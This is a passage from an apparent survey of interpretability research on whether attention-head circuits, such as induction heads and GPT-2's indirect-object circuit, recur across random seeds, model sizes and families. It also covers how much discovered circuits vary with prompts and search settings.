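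Trott acknowledges that he measured only what these heads attend to, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. A head could attend to the previous token and copy nothing that any later layer uses. His results also don't show that an induction head reads the output of these heads in each run. The results are strong evidence that the attention pattern recurs, but weaker evidence for the whole circuit recurring.

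### Heads that pick out word senses

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did test causal function, but for a different task, which was telling apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between the model's vectors for the ambiguous word in 504 pairs of sentences and checked how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. They then searched for heads that attend from the noun to the adjective that settles its meaning.

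Across the nine seeds of Pythia-14M, performance on this task improved sharply at similar checkpoints, and attention to the adjective grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. Someone who studied only one run could easily have concluded that the layer was part of the explanation.

In the main Pythia-14M model, the strongest candidates were heads 1 and 2 of layer 3. Rivière and Trott ablated them by setting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero, which makes a head attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. As a control, they did the same to heads 3 and 4 of that layer. Ablating the candidates lowered the model's score, measured as a percentage of the original, by about 21 points more than ablating the controls did. In Pythia-410M, ablating six candidate heads had a far smaller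 effect. In the layer that performed best, that effect could not be distinguished from the effect of ablating the controls. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, compared with 24 in Pythia-14M, so its other heads may perform the same function.

The researchers also put "kind of" or "sort of" between the adjective and the noun, and head 2 then attended to "of". It seems to be largely a previous-token head that looked like a word-sense head because the adjective always came immediately before the noun in the original sentences. Head 1 still attended to the adjective, but neither head did much when a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat". Several heads in the 410M model passed all these tests, so the label "word-sense head" describes them more accurately than it describes any head in the smaller model.

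Rivière and Trott found the important heads of Pythia-14M in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, as Trott had earlier. The two studies may partly have measured the same heads, so their agreement may not be fully independent evidence. Rivière and Trott also ablated heads only in the main models, so it remains untested whether the corresponding head in each of the other runs has the same causal role.

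### How far the runs diverge

Two runs can develop the same kind of head at the same time and still make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this difference in five seeds of Pythia at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For a text $s$ and two runs with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

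$$D(s) = \sum_t p_\theta(t\mid s)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(t\mid s)}{p_{\theta'}(t\mid s)},$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $t$. It is zero when the two runs give every token the same probability. The researchers averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 positions in ordinary text.

For about the first 16 steps, all the models give every token nearly equal probability, and the divergence between them barely changes. It then falls until about step 256, while the models learn how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 it rises sharply as they begin to use context. After that it slowly falls again, though faster in larger models. The smallest models hardly converge in this last phase, and finish training about as far apart as they were at the start.

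The period of sharp divergence includes the point when Trott found previous-token heads forming, so the runs were developing the same kind of head while their predictions were becoming less alike. This can happen because a previous-token head makes information about the context available, and the rest of the network can use that information in many ways. Shared heads are therefore poor evidence of shared behaviour overall. Runs agree fairly well on common words and function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they end up further apart than they were before training.

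Reconvergence begins at about the time that in-context learning improves. Fehlauer and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that induction heads are forming, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. So far the evidence for this is only that the two changes happen at about the same time. Preventing the heads from forming would be a much better test.

### Does the head explain in-context learning?

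Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. This could be false even if every transformer with two or more layers had induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which produce a vector representing the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". Literal copying can't produce that answer because "late" doesn't appear in the prompt, but a vector that represents "give the opposite" could. Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap between the two sets of heads, with function vector heads slightly deeper in the network. They concluded from their ablations that function vector heads drive in-context learning.

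Both conclusions might be right within their own scope, because the two papers measured different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt studied learning a task from a few examples, whereas Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose a broader measure, how much loss falls over the course of a text. Ordinary text repeats many names and phrases, so induction heads could account for much of the improvement there while contributing little to completing a list of opposites.

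Another reply is that induction heads and function vector heads aren't cleanly separate. Yin and Steinhardt themselves found that function vector heads have relatively high induction scores, and vice versa, so removing one kind may also remove some of what the other does. Olsson and colleagues had found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also did more abstract work. One attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of the same sentences. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task. These few chosen examples show what an induction head can do, but not how much of in-context learning it accounts for.

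Ablations don't easily settle the matter. The score that Olsson and colleagues used is the difference between the losses at two token positions, so damage to a model can increase it. If an ablation raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.3 and at token 500 from 2.6 to 2.7, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 even though both losses are worse. They found that ablating most heads other than induction heads increased the score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also warns that the effects of ablating several heads aren't simply additive, since a later layer may need only one of two heads and work reasonably well until both are ablated.

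An ablation also needs a control, because removing heads tends to harm a model regardless of what those heads do. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a good control in models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. It zeroes the output of the 2% of heads in each layer that score highest for copying, then compares the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

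The strongest claim the evidence supports for small models without MLPs is therefore that induction heads produce most of the fall in loss over a text. For large models, it is only that they contribute to the fall. Olsson and colleagues had already suggested the most likely reason that induction heads might not produce most of it in large models, which is that bigger models have room for other mechanisms built from several heads, and these might form at the same time and together matter more.

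### Does closeness to the training objective predict recurrence?

Trott suggests that induction heads recur because they operate on tokens rather than on a category people have imposed on the model, and because tracking earlier token sequences is an obvious way to get better at predicting the next token. On this view, researchers who want mechanisms that generalise should look first for those closely connected to the training objective.

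There is good evidence that the objective and the data strongly constrain how a model behaves. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three architectures (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV) on the same text, with six seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities the models gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures. All the models' predictions also went through similar phases, coming to resemble the statistics of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences.

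But Mamba and RWKV don't have a transformer's attention heads, so a different circuit must produce this behaviour in them. The objective seems to determine what a network computes more than how it computes it. One-layer transformers have the same objective as deeper ones but don't form induction heads unless someone changes how their keys work. GPT-2's use of position numbers shows that even two transformers can perform the same function in different ways.

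The proposal has more difficulty explaining the networks trained on $S_5$. They were trained only to combine two reorderings, so their mechanism for doing this was as close to the objective as possible, yet different seeds learned different representations. A close connection to the objective may make a mechanism recur only when the architecture allows few good ways to do the task. Copying from an earlier match could be such a case, since a transformer without position information in its residual stream needs some way to attach each token's identity to the token after it.

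Trott's 36 runs can't test the proposal alone because they cover only one mechanism, and a comparison needs at least one other that is further from the objective. In Pythia-14M, the heads that pick out word senses are not fully separate from previous-token heads, so they make a weak comparison even though word senses are a category from linguistics. They were about as regular in their timing as previous-token heads and varied between the same two layers, which would count against the proposal if they were a separate mechanism. The circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" is a better comparison because it has more parts and is useful in far fewer sentences.

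## The indirect-object circuit across seeds, sizes and model families

In 2022, Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers have since looked for the same circuit in models with a different seed, size, training set or architecture, and in copies of GPT-2 small that they trained further.

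### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. John is the subject and occurs twice. A reader could find the answer mechanically by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. According to Wang and colleagues, three main types of attention head do roughly this.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record that this name has occurred before, and where.
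2. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read that record from the second "John". They write a signal that makes later heads attend less to both mentions of John.
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy what they find to the output. Because of the signal from step 2, they attend mostly to Mary.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination, to separate the head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. Three heads in the later layers directly and strongly raised the right name's logit. To test whether these heads copy names in general, they passed names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five tokens more than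 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes, which incur a high loss in training. The circuit also has backup name movers, which mostly start copying names when researchers ablate the regular ones. It also contains induction heads and the previous-token heads they depend on. Here the induction heads help to signal that "John" is a repeat, although they are named for continuing repeated sequences.

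The circuit leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. So the circuit describes how attention heads pass information, but some of the computation happens in parts of the model that nobody has explained.

### Six models with the GPT-2 small architecture

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that a Stanford group had trained from different seeds. All six preferred the right name on 98.9% to 99.8% of prompts. The paper then measured how many heads it takes to change each model's answer.

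Their test is an interchange intervention on a chosen set of heads $S$, at the last token only. The base prompt might be the sentence above, and the source prompt is the same except that Mary gives the drink. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers "John" to "Mary". If $\mu_S$ is the success rate over 2,048 pairs of prompts, the circuit size at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\},$$

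which is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds more often than the threshold.

This measure is much narrower than the size of the circuit on the 2022 map. A swap at the last token can't detect the duplicate-token heads, which act earlier, at the second "John". The measure also counts only heads that are enough to redirect the answer, whereas the map was meant to include every head that helps produce it. GPT-2 small can therefore have a circuit size of 3 by this measure and 26 heads on the map. The three heads are all S-inhibition heads, as expected, because those heads move information to the last token about which name to rule out.

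The table gives the success rates. Head 8.6 means head 6 of layer 8, with both counts starting at zero.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
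| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other models needs two. These counts are unusually reliable because He and colleagues tested each head on its own and all 10,296 pairs in each model. Exactly one pair passed in each Stanford model.

GPT-2 small differs from the other five models in more than its seed, so this result does not show that the seed changes the number of heads. OpenAI trained it on a different collection of text, and the Stanford models, unlike GPT-2 small, scale down the attention scores in later layers. The five Stanford models, which differ only in seed, all need two heads at this threshold. At 95%, three of them still need two heads and the other two need three.

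The counts also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 90% to 91% would increase the count to three heads for seeds 49 and 343 and to four for GPT-2 small. The success rates are more informative. One head redirects the answer 29% to 48% of the time in the Stanford models but only 7% in GPT-2 small, where the same information seems to be spread over more heads.

In the last column of the table, the pair in each of the five Stanford models has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. The head numbers differ, but they are arbitrary. In GPT-2 small, layers 7 and 8 contain the S-inhibition heads and layers 9 and 10 contain the name movers, so each pair may consist of one head of each type. This is a guess, because He and colleagues matched heads to the published roles only in GPT-2 small, and checking it would require testing what each of the ten heads does. If it's right,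 the five seeds are more alike than "different circuits" suggests.

### How further training changes the circuit

He and colleagues also followed seed 21 through its training. Its accuracy was 80.7% after 25,000 steps and stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% from step 200,000 to the end at step 400,000. During that last period, the circuit size at a threshold of 95% went from two to three and back to two. The best pair's success rate was fairly stable, between 93.7% and 96.3%, but the circuit size changed because that rate was close to the threshold.

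Fine-tuning can change a model far more than this, because it uses data chosen to alter a particular behaviour. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and mapped the circuit again at several points. The right name's average lead over the wrong one grew from 3.56 to 11.56 after three epochs and to 26.83 after 100. The new circuits contained the same types of heads as before, plus extra heads with the same functions. One backup name mover, head 10.10, became a regular name mover. Surprisingly, the negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they work against the right answer.

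Most of the improvement came from the original heads. When the researchers ran only the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model, its lead was 9.3 after three epochs, compared with 11.50 for the new circuit. After 100 epochs, the leads were 26.24 and 26.65. The circuit described in 2022 would therefore still have been a good guide to the fine-tuned model.

Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences with wrong endings. In one dataset the last name was random, so a sentence about Mark and Rebecca could end with "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie". After three epochs, the model still gave the right name a slightly higher logit. On one prompt, the logit was 21.70 for "Mary" and 21.40 for "Elizabeth". But the S-inhibition heads had begun to suppress attention to both names in the prompt, and the name movers no longer copied the right one.

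Another dataset ended each sentence with the repeated name, as in Mark giving flowers to Mark. After five epochs, the correct name went from leading by an average of 3.55 to trailing by 11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name and the negative name movers suppressed it, while the S-inhibition heads no longer had much effect. In both cases the changes were mostly in heads that already belonged to the circuit. Retraining the damaged models on correct sentences restored their performance and a circuit much like the original.

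This is good evidence that an explanation of GPT-2 small still holds after fine-tuning on more of the same task, but not that it would hold in a new training run. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain the circuit, and adjusting existing heads is presumably easier than building new ones. The model trained on random names still gave the right answer after its mechanism had changed, so anyone reusing an old explanation can't rely on the model's answers to reveal such a change. Chhabra and colleagues found the same pattern in a second circuit, which completes the end year of an event with a year later than the start, but again only in GPT-2 small.

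### Larger models

Wang and colleagues looked only briefly at GPT-2 medium and left open whether the circuit reproduces there. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that it does. It also found that the larger model uses much of the circuit for a task that looks quite different, reading a list of coloured objects and naming the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads.

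GPT-2 medium did poorly on the colour task, and the researchers suspected that part of the shared mechanism wasn't working properly. When they adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave more as they do in the indirect-object circuit, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. They had used an explanation of one task to improve performance on another, which is stronger support for the explanation than a list of matching heads would be.

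*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of sizes, tracing circuits for several tasks, including this one, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The abilities and the types of heads behind them appeared after similar numbers of tokens at different sizes. During training, individual heads sometimes lost a function and other heads took it on, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The types of heads were therefore more consistent across training and model sizes than the individual heads were.

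They also found that larger models tend to have larger circuits. A study by He and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind in seven instruction-tuned models. In the smallest, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, redirecting the answer takes exactly three heads at a threshold of 90%. In Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters, it takes between two and seven. They found a set of seven heads that works and showed that no single head is enough, but testing all the pairs would have taken too much computation.

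The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Reproducing a behaviour takes all the parts that contribute to it, and a larger model may well have more of those, but redirecting the answer takes only the few heads that carry the decisive information to the last token. A researcher who wants to steer or monitor a large model might need only the number for redirecting the answer, while one who wants to explain the whole computation needs the number for reproducing the behaviour.

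### Three models from different families

The evidence so far comes mainly from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, each studied separately. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied the same procedure to three models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has 64 versions of each feedforward layer and sends each token through eight of them.

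Xu classified heads by what they attend to from the last token. Heads that attend to the indirect object count as name movers, and heads that attend to the subject count as S-inhibition heads. Xu then ablated the heads of each type together and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads in the same layers. The table shows the change in the model's accuracy, in percentage points, after each ablation. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction was the right name. The average effect of ten random choices of heads is in brackets where Xu reports it.

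| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

Previous-token heads mattered most in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the procedure carries over to new models but the circuit doesn't, and that it makes no sense to look for a single circuit behind an ability across model families at this scale.

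The table better supports a weaker conclusion, that heads that attend to the subject help to separate the two names in all three models, as they do in GPT-2 small. Ablating S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 33 points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo. These heads rank first in OLMo and second in Pythia only because Pythia depends even more on something else. In OLMoE they seem to do nothing, but that's partly because the table measures accuracy. OLMoE often predicts a word that isn't a name, which lowers its accuracy to 58.6%, yet it ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. Ablating its S-inhibition heads cut the right name's average lead from 3.95 to 0.95.

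Removing Pythia's name movers slightly improved accuracy, so Xu concludes that they merely read off an answer that earlier layers have already worked out. But selecting heads by attention can't separate name movers from negative name movers, which attend to the same name but push its logit the other way. If the five heads include some of each, their effects could cancel. Backup heads might also have taken over, as they do in GPT-2 small. When Xu ablated the name movers together with the S-inhibition heads, the wrong name had the higher logit on average, and accuracy fell by 53 points. This drop was 20 points larger than when Xu ablated the S-inhibition heads alone, so the name movers probably do contribute something.

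Pythia's dependence on previous-token heads is the most surprising result in the table. In GPT-2 small, those heads pass information to the induction heads, which help detect the repeated name. That can't be the main reason Pythia depends on them, since ablating its induction heads lowered its score by only one point. Ablating the previous-token heads doesn't simply break the model either, because Pythia's accuracy on the end-year task didn't change. Tigges and colleagues found that the types of heads in this circuit recur across Pythia sizes. That could be consistent with the ablation results if Pythia 1B has the familiar heads but they depend on an earlier route, and Xu suggests that the model uses both an early and a late route.

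Even where the models clearly differ, the comparison can't show why. Pythia and OLMo differ in training data, several design details and how they split text into tokens. OLMo and OLMoE are more alike, with the same kind of training data and a similar design apart from the experts. But Xu had only one training run of each model, so the seed could be responsible for any of the differences. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), trained a model with 51 million parameters from six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text, and the runs all used different heads. That result doesn't settle whether the most important type of head would also change with the seed.

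Results were similarly mixed on the other three tasks, which were the end-year task, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same most important type of head with an effect of similar size. That depends on what counts as similar, because on the city task previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and ablating them lowered performance by 32 points in one and 38 in the other. Some of the effects are also hard to interpret. Ablating five heads chosen for the sequence task lowered OLMo's performance by 81 points, but all five were in its first layer, where ablating five random heads lowered it by 58 on average.

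Previous-token heads ranked first for OLMoE on all three of these tasks, and Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models in general build other abilities on them. This generalizes from one model to a whole class, and on the end-year task the lead was only about one point. It still gives a definite prediction for other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral.

### Can GPT-2 small do the task at all?

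Xu chose larger models because GPT-2 small apparently couldn't do the task. A model listed as "GPT-2 124M" ranked the right name first on 13% of prompts and ranked it above the wrong name on only 57%, barely better than guessing. The 57% figure contradicts Wang and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and He and colleagues, who put it at 99.6%. If 57% were right, there would be hardly any behaviour for the 2022 circuit to explain.

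Different prompts probably don't explain this gap. Xu used the template "When … and … went to the …, … gave a … to", which nearly matches the example sentence that the other two teams give. Xu's set of names and places was smaller, but that shouldn't make a nearly perfect model perform at chance. All three larger models ranked the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of the same prompts, so the prompts themselves seem sound.

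A more likely explanation is that this was a different model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu also lists a "GPT-2 124M", which has the GPT-2 small architecture but was trained with nanoGPT, an open-source training program, on the FineWeb-10B dataset. It isn't the model that OpenAI released. The later paper probably used the same network, though it doesn't state this. If it did, the results no longer conflict. Seed 21 of the Stanford models shows that such a network can be much worse at the task early in training.

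The low score is then evidence about one network and its training, not about what models with 124 million parameters can do. Xu describes a billion parameters as the smallest scale in the study at which models reliably solve the task. This would be wrong as a general claim about scale, because the five Stanford models have the same number of parameters as GPT-2 small and are at least 98.9% accurate. The mix-up also shows why an interpretability paper should identify the exact checkpoint it studied, since many different networks share the architecture named "GPT-2 124M".

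### Whether the task requires this circuit

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) shows that a very small model can do the task in at least one other way. This is evidence against the explanation that the circuit recurs simply because there is no alternative. The study uses a symbolic version of the task, in which each input is two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model has to give the other. With six possible names, there are only 60 inputs.

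A transformer with one layer and one head identified the two names in the input but gave each a probability of about 50%. With two heads in the layer, it got every input right. The first head writes roughly the sum of the two names, and the second writes mostly the difference between them. For example, if the first head adds 1 to both names' logits, and the second adds 1 to the right name's logit and subtracts 1 from the wrong one's, the right name gets 2 and the wrong one gets 0.

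Heads in the same layer can't read one another's output, so this model has no chain from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads to name movers. Its solution might not work in English, where there are thousands of names and they can appear anywhere in the sentence. The model also trained on all 60 inputs, so the study doesn't test whether the solution extends to names the model hasn't seen.

Like the networks trained on $S_5$, this one is evidence against Trott's suggestion about closeness to the training objective. The task was its entire objective, yet it learned something other than the circuit in GPT-2 small. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large pretrained models are more complicated because those models have to learn many tasks at once. The overlap Merullo and colleagues found between the circuits for the name and colour tasks is consistent with this. A language model needs heads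 that detect repeated words and heads that copy earlier words for all kinds of text, and it may combine them for the indirect-object task because it already has them.

On that view, the circuit should recur in models with similar general-purpose heads, even though sentences like the one about Mary and John are rare in training. The relative importance of each type of head could vary with what else the heads do in each model. This explanation could be tested on the five Stanford models, because each has a single pair of heads that redirects the answer. If the explanation is right, ablating that pair should also worsen the model's performance on other tasks that require it to ignore one earlier word and copy another.

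## Circuits that change with the inputs and the discovery settings

Researchers who compare models usually assume that each model has one circuit for a task and that a careful search will find it. Several studies have tested this by searching the same model repeatedly with different prompts or settings. The searches often return different circuits, and researchers disagree about whether those circuits also work differently.

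### How a program finds a circuit

Wang and colleagues mapped the indirect-object circuit by hand, but most later studies use software that treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

The search requires pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted to remove the information the answer depends on. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which has three main steps.

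1. Score each edge. The program performs an interchange intervention on one edge, with the corrupted prompt as the source, and measures how much the output changes. It averages this score over many prompts.
2. Prune. The program keeps only the highest-scoring edges.
3. Evaluate. It runs the model with clean values on the edges it kept and corrupted values on all the others, and compares the result with the full model.

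ACDC, a 2023 algorithm, combines the first two steps by testing edges one at a time and removing each one if the output stays close to the original without it. This is slow, so faster methods estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in an edge's value. The most common are edge attribution patching (EAP) and a more accurate version, EAP-IG, which averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted input and the clean one.

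To compare two circuits with edge sets $A$ and $B$, researchers usually calculate the Jaccard overlap,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Suppose five edges have average scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29, and the program keeps the top three. On a new sample of prompts, the third edge scores 0.30 and the fourth 0.31. The two circuits now share two edges out of four, so their overlap is only 0.5, although no score changed by more than 0.01. A low overlap can therefore mean that the model does something quite different on the new prompts, or only that several edges were close to the cutoff.

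### Prompts that should defeat the indirect-object circuit

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small removes the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this can't work. One version adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so a rule that removes the most repeated name would answer "John" instead of "Mary".

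The table shows the right name's average lead over the wrong one, for the whole model and for the published circuit alone. Faithfulness here is the circuit's lead divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

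The full model does worse on the new prompts, but the circuit does about as well as before, even though its supposed algorithm should fail on them. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers evaluate circuits. In the full model, the heads that detect repeated names receive information from every name in the prompt. The published circuit keeps only the route from the second "John", because the other routes made little difference on the original prompts. Running the circuit alone ablates those routes, so the heads can detect only John as a repeat, and the circuit does very well because John is always the wrong answer.

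In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John". The circuit's high score is therefore a side effect of the ablation and is weak evidence of how the model handles these prompts.

When the researchers mapped new circuits for the two variants, they found all the same heads, plus some extra edges from the added words. Edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads does, but the three-step algorithm doesn't, because it can't explain why the full model still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time when both names are repeated.

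### One task in different wordings

Rai and colleagues tested transfer between wordings more broadly. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the grammar, complexity or subject matter. The tasks were the indirect-object task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, which asks questions such as what box D contains after "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit, kept the top 5% of edges, and scored the circuit on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

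The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit transferred to the other. Only one circuit transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one large failure, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. All nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants transferred both ways, as one would expect if induction heads are mainly responsible for the behavior. Only 3 of the 21 indirect-object pairs did, none of them in GPT-2 small.

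This doesn't necessarily conflict with Nainani's team finding the same heads on every variant, since the same heads could be connected differently. The two studies also define success differently. Rai's team counts only how far a circuit falls short of the model, so a circuit that outperforms the model, as in the table above, would pass their test.

One-way transfers are hard to interpret because the circuit for a complicated sentence may contain everything needed for an easier one, in which case the two variants could share a mechanism. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are therefore the best evidence for separate mechanisms within a task.

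The study also shows that a circuit with a high faithfulness score can contain more than one mechanism. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, worse than having no circuit, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. The researchers then searched for one circuit on a mix of the two sets of prompts. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Only 28% of its edges belonged to both separate circuits, while 15% came from the addition circuit alone and 55% from the entity-binding circuit alone. Someone who thought the mixed prompts were one task would have had no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

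Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a separate circuit on each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The paper draws the more pessimistic conclusion that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

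Low overlap alone is weak support for this. In the study by Rai's team, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so overlap did not distinguish circuits that worked on each other's prompts from those that worked in only one direction. The median was somewhat lower, at 0.45, for pairs that did not transfer either way.

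Wu's team also tested whether models trained to have mostly zero weights would use one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but for one of the tasks, overlap with a different task's circuits rose about as much, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same parts for everything.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change to the inputs. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words, and then the first five again. The right answer was the sixth word. Four conditions each used words of similar frequency in the model's training text, ranging from rare words in one condition to very common words in another. A fifth condition sampled words according to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times per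 condition on each of five Pythia models, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The table gives the average overlap between circuits from the same frequency band and from different ones.

| Model | Same band, new words | Different bands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

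Word frequency has a real but tiny effect on which edges the search selects. Most of the difference between circuits comes from drawing new words, even within the same frequency band. The circuits still perform equally well on each other's prompts. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample from its band was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own sample.

To test whether the remaining differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. Edges specialised for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (73 percentage points) as on the band they came from (76 points). Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three searches of their band, so they seem to be largely interchangeable.

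The edges common to all five conditions recover 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The larger models may have several routes that do the same job, with each search keeping only some of them. Previous-token and induction heads are concentrated in the core shared by all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this core includes all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

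An interchange intervention supports the same conclusion without relying on any circuit. The researchers replaced the model's state at the last token with its state from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

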